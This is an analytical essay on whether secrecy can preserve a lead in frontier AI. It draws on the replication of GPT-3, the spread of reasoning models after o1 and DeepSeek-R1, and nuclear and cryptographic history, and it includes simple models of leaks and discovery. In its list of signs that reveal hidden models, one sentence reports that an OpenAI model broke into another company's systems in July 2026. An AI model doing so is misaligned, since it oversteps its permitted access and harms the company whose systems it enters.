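A technical paper usually includes the central idea, measurements showing that it works, and some of the settings. It often leaves out the training data, the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and the attempts that failed. Readers have to fill those gaps with their own experiments.

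A government can stop new papers, as far as the law allows, but it can't recall old ones. After a ban, the published techniques would remain available but gradually go out of date. Suppose papers had disclosed every advance until the ban, new techniques cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and a rival learns only from papers and invents nothing. To match someone with the latest techniques, the rival would need about 1.7 times as much compute after six months, 3 times as much after a year and 9 times as much after two years. Real rivals do their own research and would fall behind more slowly, so a ban would achieve little in its first months.

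### Copying GPT-3 from its paper

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the design and settings of a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI kept the weights, training software and dataset private. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, completed in late 2022, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out how the capability had spread. From public documents and exchanges with about 30 experts, he estimated when each developer built its model, what the model cost and what held the developer back.

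DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3, but by then its largest model had only 20 billion parameters.

DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for a year. Dating the model by its paper would have put OpenAI's lead at 19 months instead of seven.

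Cottier ranks compute ahead of engineering expertise as an obstacle, and the costs fit that ranking. He estimates that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. He puts the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, the copy. Much of the drop came from better chips, so waiting made copying cheaper, and secrecy about methods could not have prevented that.

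He also estimates what the published and unpublished pieces were worth to followers (90% ranges in brackets):

| Piece | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect on followers |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Yes | Saved 8% of the compute cost of replication (1% to 20%) |
| Training software | No | The lack of public software delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six) and Meta by two weeks (one to six) |
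| Training data | No | The lack of data, and of software to prepare it, delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (one to ten) |

On these figures, the details saved developers weeks or months. The strongest rivals probably gained more from the idea that a much larger model would be much better. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and Cottier thinks they mainly lacked this insight. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its work on scaling laws, he guesses that another developer would have arrived at one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

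OpenAI's secrecy about the missing pieces also became less effective as others published. Nvidia released training software, and other groups released datasets and smaller models. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of the pieces needed to build a model speeds up the spread of the model itself.

His estimates are one researcher's judgements from a few cases in one field, and he warns that many span a factor of ten. He left out theft and leaks because they didn't seem to have played a part. Far more laboratories work on language models in 2026 than in 2020, so rivals would probably rediscover a comparable insight sooner now.

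### AlphaFold 2 before its paper

Academics nearly matched AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, before its paper came out. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It won an international prediction contest in late 2020, where DeepMind outlined its approach, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until July 2021.

By the time DeepMind published its AlphaFold 2 paper, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences, and that it predicted a protein's shape in one continuous process, using a component suited to three-dimensional geometry. The team did not know the exact architecture, the quantity DeepMind trained the system to minimise, or the training tricks. The two papers appeared on the same day, about seven months after the contest.

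RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. Withholding AlphaFold 2's details therefore preserved its lead in accuracy but did not stop others from building a similar system.

This was easier than reproducing a frontier language model would be, because the academics needed only 64 graphics chips for four weeks and their laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades. In 2026, a university team with an equally good outline of a frontier model could not afford to train it.

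### How the leading laboratories stopped publishing

When OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, it included the fitted formulas, so rivals could estimate the return on a larger training run before paying for one. In March 2023 it released a report of about a hundred pages on GPT-4 but, citing competition and safety, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It still gave rivals useful information by disclosing that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

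A few months earlier, Cottier had estimated a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about language models. In June 2024, Situational Awareness said that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances.

Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the newspaper's account, in which "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer papers now. Managers blocked some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini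 Above All*.

If a paper is published after a six-month delay, followers may already have matched the performance it describes, but they can still learn a cheaper way to reach it.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. In April, Epoch AI described researchers at weaker laboratories learning from gossip, from new colleagues and by reconstructing methods from public information. They would hardly need to do this if the leading laboratories published everything. Meta, once the strongest American advocate of open models, reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next model closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

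Commercial reasons have already led companies to publish much less of their research, without any government order. Classification would add criminal penalties and extend the secrecy to universities and the American laboratories that still publish. It would have much less effect on the newest methods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already withhold them.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

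An American ban would also leave foreign papers in circulation. Two techniques from DeepSeek's reports of 2024 show how much those can carry.

Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. An ordinary Transformer stores a long set of numbers for every earlier token for later reference. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed summary instead, which DeepSeek reported cut the stored data by 93% compared with its own earlier model.

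The other technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Earlier methods usually trained a second model to judge how promising each answer was. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares the answers with one another. If answer *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

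Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The correct ones get a signal of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. Anyone who can read the formula can use it, though they still need good questions and a reliable way to mark the answers.

American developers use Chinese methods. The Allen Institute for AI built the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 model on GRPO. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order that researchers at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi published in 2021. American laboratories don't publish the designs of their closed models, so it is mostly unknown which Chinese methods those models use.

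DeepSeek's reports also have gaps. In its R1 report of January 2025, the company described two approaches that had failed, which authors rarely do, but it did not release the training data. Other developers could copy the method and avoid the two failed approaches, but they had to assemble their own data.

Chinese companies' openness is a business decision they can reverse. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example, but may since have returned to closed releases. The American government could influence these decisions only indirectly.

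While Chinese laboratories keep publishing, an American laboratory that does not publish can read their work without sharing its own. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, made the same argument for secrecy in 1939.

### The fission papers

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results from Germany. *Scientists with a secret*, published by the historian Spencer Weart in 1976, reconstructs what happened next.

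Enrico Fermi, who led the work at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" In March he reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia group's papers. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had just published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard argued that Columbia should withhold its papers anyway. It would know Joliot's results while Joliot would not know Columbia's, he reasoned, and the French would eventually have to stop publishing too.

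Leading British physicists promised to support the secrecy plan, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot's team refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. They disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement, and a mistaken news release had convinced them that Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research followed in both countries.

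The war made physicists more willing to keep their research secret. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to weapons. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government participation.

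Some papers were delayed for years. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their first results on plutonium to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, and the journal printed them in April 1946. By then the government had already described much of the bomb project publicly in its own Smyth Report. The editor's list of delayed papers had 18 items, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

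The most valuable secret may have been Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, in spring 1940, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he eventually agreed. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

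Situational Awareness dates Fermi's result to the autumn and argues that the Germans' mistake doomed their project. Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, because German officials also concluded in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time, and they never funded it on the American scale. Secrecy gained far more than the few months a correct measurement would have taken, but only because the Germans made an error the Americans could not have counted on.

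### What the silence told Georgy Flerov

The same silence led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to conclude that the Americans had a secret project. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it, and he later noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in The New York Review of Books in 1995.

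According to an account quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Flerov's letter may not have mattered much. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had also supplied a British government report that judged a bomb feasible, but the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, feared that the British had planted the spies' documents. The absence of journal articles was evidence that did not depend on spies.

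Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists had been publishing so much. If papers on a subject normally appear at a rate of λ a month, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none for *t* months is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A laboratory that averages two papers a month on how it trains its models would go six months without publishing one by chance about six times in a million. If it averages one paper a year, the probability is about 61%, so a six-month gap is almost no evidence that it has stopped publishing them.

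The leading AI laboratories are now closer to the second case. If the government secretly classified a project inside one of them, rivals could learn little from the absence of papers, because they would expect the company to withhold its best work anyway. Under DeepMind's embargo, rivals also could not tell a late paper from one that officials had stopped.

Rivals would notice much more easily if universities or openly publishing laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, or if one subject or a few well-known authors disappeared from an otherwise steady flow of papers. Officials could make the gap less obvious by letting harmless papers through, as Breit's committee did. If secrecy required a new law, rivals would learn of it directly, because Congress would have to pass the law in public.

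### What closing publication costs

Researchers build their reputations on papers. Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* found that in 2022 they still had a strong incentive to publish details of training and design. Szilard addressed the same problem in 1940 by proposing extra pay for physicists who were not yet well known and were asked not to publish. Breit promised to publish withheld papers later with their original dates, so that physicists would still get credit for them. Seaborg and Edwin McMillan received credit despite the delay, sharing the 1951 Nobel Prize for work that included withheld plutonium results.

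Many AI researchers may be willing to give up publishing for higher pay. The economist Scott Stern found in a 2004 study of biologists' job offers that employers who let scientists publish tended to pay less. If AI researchers would accept a fifth less for the right to publish, a laboratory that withdrew it from 1,000 people earning $350,000 each would have to pay them about $88 million more a year in total. Frontier developers spend far more than that on compute, and leading laboratories that already restrict publication may be paying some of this extra amount now. Universities would find it much harder to afford.

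Secrecy also prevents outside criticism. The German carbon error lasted partly because nobody could check it against Fermi's figure, and a secretive American laboratory could make a similar mistake. Companies may use secrecy to hide bad news. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

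Publication can bring out facts that a company would not have volunteered. When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to *Nature*, reviewers asked about the training data. The company told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model might have been trained on web text generated by other AI systems. The reviewers couldn't verify this, but the claim is now on record, and a leaked dataset or a former employee could contradict it.

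Academia contributes more to progress at the frontier than Situational Awareness suggests when it calls academia "surprisingly irrelevant". In 2022 researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks so that the chip moves less data to and from its slower memory, and developers across the industry adopted it. Academics can improve only systems whose workings they can see. If American laboratories and universities could no longer publish on frontier methods, outside researchers would have to work mainly from Chinese papers and open-weight models, and Chinese laboratories would be well placed to use what those researchers found.

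## The demonstration that a capability exists

A rival that gets no files, answers, papers or former employees from a developer can still learn that the developer has succeeded. This does not reveal the method, but it is useful because research can fail, and the rival now knows that success is possible.

### What one fact is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 500 if the idea behind it works. If the chance of success is *p*, the average gain is 500*p* − 100, so the project breaks even at 20%. A laboratory that gives the idea a 10% chance would lose 50 on average, so it doesn't start. Once someone else has shown that the idea works, the laboratory would gain 400 from the same project.

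The news therefore matters most to laboratories that doubted the idea. A laboratory that already gave it a 30% chance expected an average gain of 50 and was probably working on it. Doubters don't need proof to change their minds. A credible rumour that raises their estimate from 10% to 30% is enough to turn an average loss of 50 into an average gain of 50.

The example assumes that the rival knows how to build the thing, but usually it knows only the goal. If *n* methods look equally plausible, exactly one works, and each costs 100 to test, a rival that tests them one at a time will test (*n* + 1)/2 on average. Its expected gain is

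$$500 - 100 \times \frac{n+1}{2}$$

That comes to 400 with one method, 200 with five and nothing with nine. A hint that rules out six of the nine methods is worth 300. A rival with plenty of compute can also test five methods at once, which uses up all the profit but takes no longer than a single test.

The gain can be smaller in practice. The leader may have needed far more compute than the rival has, and may already have taken the customers by the time the rival succeeds.

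Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough makes others realise they can do it too. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. But Landy had already come within about three seconds of four minutes several times, so he might have managed it that year anyway. Similarly, laboratories that quickly match an AI breakthrough might have achieved it without the demonstration.

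### What OpenAI revealed with o1

OpenAI developed o1, the first reasoning model, without any assurance that the approach would work. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, its researchers described years of work, much of which came to nothing. OpenAI's leaders kept funding it because they believed that something like it had to work. Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers, was less confident at the start and described the first good results as an "aha moment".

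Press reports gave rivals some warning. In November 2023 they described an OpenAI project called Q\* that could solve school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 they described a reasoning project called Strawberry.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it explained that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to write a long chain of thought (its working) before answering. Scores rose steadily both with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, solved 74%. OpenAI also published examples of the model's chains of thought.

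The o1 release gave rivals much more than proof that the capability existed. They learned the general method, that further spending on it would pay off, and roughly what results to expect. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, the exact rewards or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought from customers, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison takes this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models trained on those chains of thought.

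Several methods still fitted the description. Outside researchers who tried to reconstruct o1 that autumn explored trees of alternative reasoning steps and models that grade each step. DeepSeek tried similar ideas and gave them up.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

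*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple method that worked. The researchers gave a large base model problems with answers that software could check, and rewarded correct final answers in the right format without grading the steps. During this training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training made its reasoning easier to read and improved its general usefulness.

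| Test | o1 (December 2024 version) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | rating 2,061 | rating 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA, recall of facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 nearly matched o1 at contest problems but was well behind at recalling facts. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own.

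Epoch AI's speculative estimate that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute depends on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute.

Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This excludes the base model, salaries and the cost of finding a recipe that worked. DeepSeek hardly needed a demonstration to justify spending $294,000. If success was worth $30 million to the company, the training was worth trying even with a 1% chance of working. Knowing that a working recipe existed would have helped most with the search for one.

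Other laboratories followed just as quickly. In the same week as R1, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model from Moonshot AI also matched o1 without tree search or step-by-step grading. Epoch AI's author has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and he finds this plausible. If it is true, either OpenAI's hints were nearly enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reproduce the method, or Anthropic had already done most of the work.

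### How much credit the demonstration deserves

International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that winter that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works. That view is convenient for a company whose rivals are catching up, and at least three other things could explain DeepSeek's speed.

First, DeepSeek had a head start. It published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Guo and colleagues also describe a test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model from August 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. They chose this model because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's reasoning. They don't say clearly whether they ran the test before o1 came out. If they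 did, DeepSeek had its own evidence that the method worked before o1's release.

OpenAI's description of its method may also have helped. No one outside DeepSeek can tell how much its researchers learned from o1's existence and how much they learned from the announcement.

DeepSeek may also have trained on OpenAI's answers. In late January OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation by groups in China, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). DeepSeek denies adding such answers on purpose. Its base model picked some up from web pages, but they can't have included o1's reasoning, because by DeepSeek's account the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, before o1 was released. The machine-learning researcher Lewis Tunstall told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't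 be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but attempts at replication suggested to him that its recipe would work without them.

The demonstration can't account for GRPO or the base model, and o1's behaviour did not reveal that rewarding only final answers would be enough. But the demonstration may have affected how long DeepSeek persisted. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it made substantial gains only after switching to larger ones. If those failures came after September 2024, o1's success gave DeepSeek good reason to blame the size of the models rather than the idea. DeepSeek does not date the failures, but it reports that promising results on a model of about 30 billion parameters gave it the confidence to scale up, so at least some of that confidence came from its own experiments.

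The dates are consistent with o1 having sped DeepSeek up by some months, but they do not show that DeepSeek would have failed to build a reasoning model without o1.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the world that such a weapon could be built. President Truman announced the same day that the project, which he called "the greatest scientific gamble in history", had cost $2 billion and employed 125,000 people at its peak.

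Ten German scientists heard the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were holding them and secretly recording their conversations. Several refused to believe it at first. That evening Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, told a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture with a much better theory and an estimate in kilograms. His only information about the bomb came from broadcasts and newspapers. He had known the necessary physics for years, but he worked the problem out properly only after learning that somebody had built a bomb.

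The explosion did not show how the Americans had made the material, but on 12 August the US government published much of that information in a report by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained that the project had made plutonium in graphite reactors and had separated uranium-235 in several ways. A foreign government could now skip years of doubt about which methods were worth building a factory for.

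The report left out implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. It also left out important engineering details, such as the material of the barriers used to separate uranium. The first version mentioned that a fission product could "poison" a reactor and interrupt the chain reaction. A later edition dropped the passage, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the deletion.

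On 20 August Stalin put Lavrenty Beria in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies had already supplied a description of the implosion design, so Stalin did not need Hiroshima to learn the method. The explosion raised the project's priority. Before then, Soviet physicists had been short of money and uranium, and Beria had distrusted the spies' documents.

After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union still took four years to test a bomb, slightly longer than the United States had taken from the start of the Manhattan Project, because it had to find uranium and build reactors and factories.

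### Whether a developer can hide a capability

Rivals get no encouragement from a capability they don't know exists. If a developer hides a breakthrough for *h* months and rivals need another *r* months to match it once they see it, the lead lasts *h* + *r* months, unless they find the breakthrough independently sooner. For reasoning models, this gives a lead of about 14 months, from the first reports of Q\* to the release of R1. The early version was probably much weaker than o1, so this figure overstates OpenAI's lead at any one level of ability.

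Companies have kept models to themselves for months. Buck and Anders say OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. In 2026 Anthropic published test results for the unreleased Mythos Preview only a month after its staff began using it. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months without losing ground to competitors.

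AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) expects the opposite, because a company with a model that speeds up AI research has a strong reason not to share it. The two views fit different circumstances. In a close race, a company that waits may lose customers to a rival's equivalent model. A company far ahead has less to lose by waiting, and Buck and Anders agree that releases could slow if one company's models began to speed up its research.

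Hiding a model also means hiding the signs of it:

- **Announcements:** In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rivals learned that the goal was within reach months before anyone could use the model.
- **Fundraising:** Investors asked for billions of dollars want evidence that the research is working, and each one who sees it is another person who could talk.
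- **Data centres:** Anyone can photograph a huge building and its power lines. These indicate how much compute a developer has, though not what its best model can do.
- **Incidents:** In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. A model that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, also gives away some of what it can do.
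- **Gossip:** Buck and Anders report that some AI companies track rumours about their competitors quite well.

Governments may require some disclosure too. Buck and Anders point out that a California law, SB 53, makes developers report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. The reports do not have to be public, but they increase the number of people who know about the models.

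A company could suppress some of these signs, but it would have trouble raising money without showing anyone results, and it would earn nothing from a model it didn't sell. A government project would avoid both problems. Britain's wartime reading of German ciphers, known as Ultra, remained secret from the public until 1974, although commanders had used it throughout the war. Before attacking ships that Ultra had located, they often sent out reconnaissance aircraft so the Germans would think a plane had spotted the ships.

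Ultra suggests that a state can hide a capability for decades if it uses the capability carefully and gives its enemies another explanation for the results. AI would be harder to hide if the government wanted it to transform the economy, because millions of people would see what it could do.

### Discovery without a leak

Even perfect secrecy cannot stop somebody else from discovering the same capability independently. The classic example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key that decrypts it.

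James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, heard about the problem and found a method, reportedly in one evening. It relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

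GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. Researchers in the United States had rediscovered it two decades earlier, with no known help from a leak.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption as a concept | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3 years |
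| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |

Secrecy also slowed GCHQ. Both there and in open research, somebody described the goal before anyone had a practical method of encryption. Finding the method then took over three years at GCHQ, where few people knew of the problem, and about a year in open research, where Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman reportedly tried some 40 schemes before they found one that worked. GCHQ gained little from the secrecy, because it saw hardly any practical use for the idea with the computers of the time.

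How long a secret lasts depends on how many others are looking. The earlier formula for leaks assumed that *n* people know a secret and each gives it away with probability *p* in a given year. If *m* rival teams are also looking for it, and each would find it at an average rate of *q* times a year, the secret lasts about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{np + mq}$$

years. Say that 50 people know it and each has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of leaking it. If three rival teams would each need 20 years on average, the secret lasts about 5 years, and stopping every leak would extend that to 6.7. If ten teams would each need only 5 years, it lasts about six months, and stopping every leak would gain four days.

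GCHQ was in something like the first position, since hardly anyone outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s. Frontier AI looks more like the second. Three companies knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad two days after OpenAI did, which was far too soon to have copied OpenAI's work.

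The formula treats the teams as independent, but a demonstration affects all of them at once. It increases *m*, because laboratories that had dismissed the idea start work on it, and it increases *q*, because those already working on it spend more and are slower to give up. A developer that expects its rivals to need years may therefore find that they need only months once it shows its model to the public.

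## How closing some channels changes a lead

A rival with several ways to copy an advance will normally use the fastest. Suppose it could match a leader's new model in 2 months by stealing the training code, in 5 months by hiring an engineer who wrote it, or in 12 months by doing its own research.

| What the leader closes | Rival's lag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 months |
| Hiring only | 2 months |
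| Theft only | 5 months |
| Theft and hiring | 12 months |

Restricting hiring adds nothing to the lead while the rival can still steal the code, but adds 7 months once it can't. Judging each measure separately would therefore suggest a total gain of 3 months, although together they add 10. Nobody can forbid a rival's own research, so secrecy can achieve at most 12 months here.

These figures treat the times as certain. If they are only averages, and the rival tries all three routes at once with independent luck, it succeeds after

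$$\frac{1}{1/2 + 1/5 + 1/12} \approx 1.3$$

months on average. Restricting hiring alone raises that to 1.7 months, and stopping theft alone raises it to 3.5. Closing a slower route is then not quite worthless, but it gains the leader less than two weeks.

The fastest route also depends on the advance. A rival may copy a model's programming skill most quickly from its answers, but those answers may reveal nothing about a trick that makes training cheaper.

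### Routes that work together

Two weak channels can add up to a strong one. Suppose a rival sees nine plausible methods and needs a month to test each. It learns from the leader's demonstration that one of them works. Finding that method takes five months on average, and the training run that follows takes about three more, by Epoch AI's figure, so the rival succeeds after about eight months on average.

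Suppose the rival hires a researcher who left the leader before the breakthrough. She knows that six of the nine methods failed, but not whether any of the others works. With only her information, the rival might never start. If it has also seen the demonstration, it has three methods left to test, so it searches for two months on average and finishes after five.

In this case the leader gains by closing either channel. If it keeps the researcher, the rival takes eight months instead of five, and if it hides the breakthrough, the rival may never begin. A channel that looks slow on its own can therefore be worth closing, unless a faster one has already given the rival everything it needs.

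### When secrecy slows the leader

So far secrecy has cost the leader nothing. To include the cost, suppose that copying keeps a rival a constant four months behind. The leader then closes every channel, and the new rules slow its research to a fraction *s* of its former pace. The rival has to rely on its own research, which proceeds at a fraction *r* of that same former pace. After *t* months, the lead is

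$$4 + (s - r)\,t$$

months of progress, where a month of progress is what the leader used to achieve in a month. This is the lead after two years:

| Rival's own pace (*r*) | Leader at 90% | Leader at 75% | Leader at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 | −3.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | −0.8 | −4.4 |

A leader working at 90% of its former pace extends its lead only if *r* is below 0.9. If *r* is 0.95, the leader would have done better to let the copying continue. Negative numbers mean the rival has overtaken the leader.

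The lag in calendar time is somewhat longer than these figures, because a slow rival needs more than a month to make a month's progress. At a pace of 0.7, it would need over 12 months to make 8.8 months' progress.

The leader also reaches each level of capability later. At 90% speed, it makes 21.6 months of progress in two years, so it can have a longer lead but a worse model than it would have had without secrecy.

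The leader does worst when secrecy slows its progress but leaves a fast channel open. If the rival can still copy everything within four months, the leader loses 2.4 months of progress over the two years and the lag stays at four months. If the fastest remaining channel takes five months, a rival with a pace of 0.7 falls further behind for about three months, until copying becomes faster than its own research, and then stays five months behind.

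### Chips, money and the leader's own AI

The formula treats all progress as research, but some of it comes from buying more chips. Take threefold yearly progress in techniques and fivefold growth in the compute used for frontier training runs, the rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Together that makes 15-fold, and the share due to techniques is

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.41$$

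If secrecy affects only techniques, and both sides' compute keeps growing equally fast, the lead grows or shrinks by only 41% as much as the table shows. At *r* = 0.7 the lead after two years is 5.9 months instead of 8.8, and at *r* = 0.95 it is 3.5 months instead of 2.8.

A difference in chips could easily matter more than secrecy. If the rival's training compute grew threefold a year and the leader's fivefold, the lead would lengthen by about 4.5 months over the two years even without secrecy. But in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries that China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, in which case better techniques might be the only advantage America had left.

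Money affects both paces. Lost sales slow the leader, and a rival may respond to secrecy by spending more on its own research, especially if a government pays. If that raised *r* from 0.7 to 0.8, the 8.8-month lead in the table would fall to 6.4 months.

The largest omission is that the leader's own AI could speed up its research. If the AI made research 1.5 times as fast, a leader slowed to 90% of its normal speed would work at 135%, and its lead over a rival at 95% would grow to 13.6 months in two years. The 10% slowdown would matter little by comparison, provided the rival couldn't steal the AI model.

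### How much secrecy slows research

Nobody has published a measurement of *s* for an AI laboratory. AI Frontiers expects completely isolated networks to slow development and put off recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture, but gives no number.

At Los Alamos, young army technicians did bomb calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took over the group, recalled decades later that it had finished three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then got permission to tell the technicians about the bomb, and they finished nine problems in three months. Feynman thought they invented better methods because they understood what the work was for.

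That would be a ninefold difference, but it is one man's recollection, and the group also had a new leader and new ways of running the machines. AI researchers under strict secrecy would still know what they were building, but would be more likely to lack another team's results. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years despite its compartments, though with a budget that few projects have ever had.

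Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War, on about one application in 25. The secrecy worked, in that new technical terms from the hidden patents rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until after the war. The government lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945.

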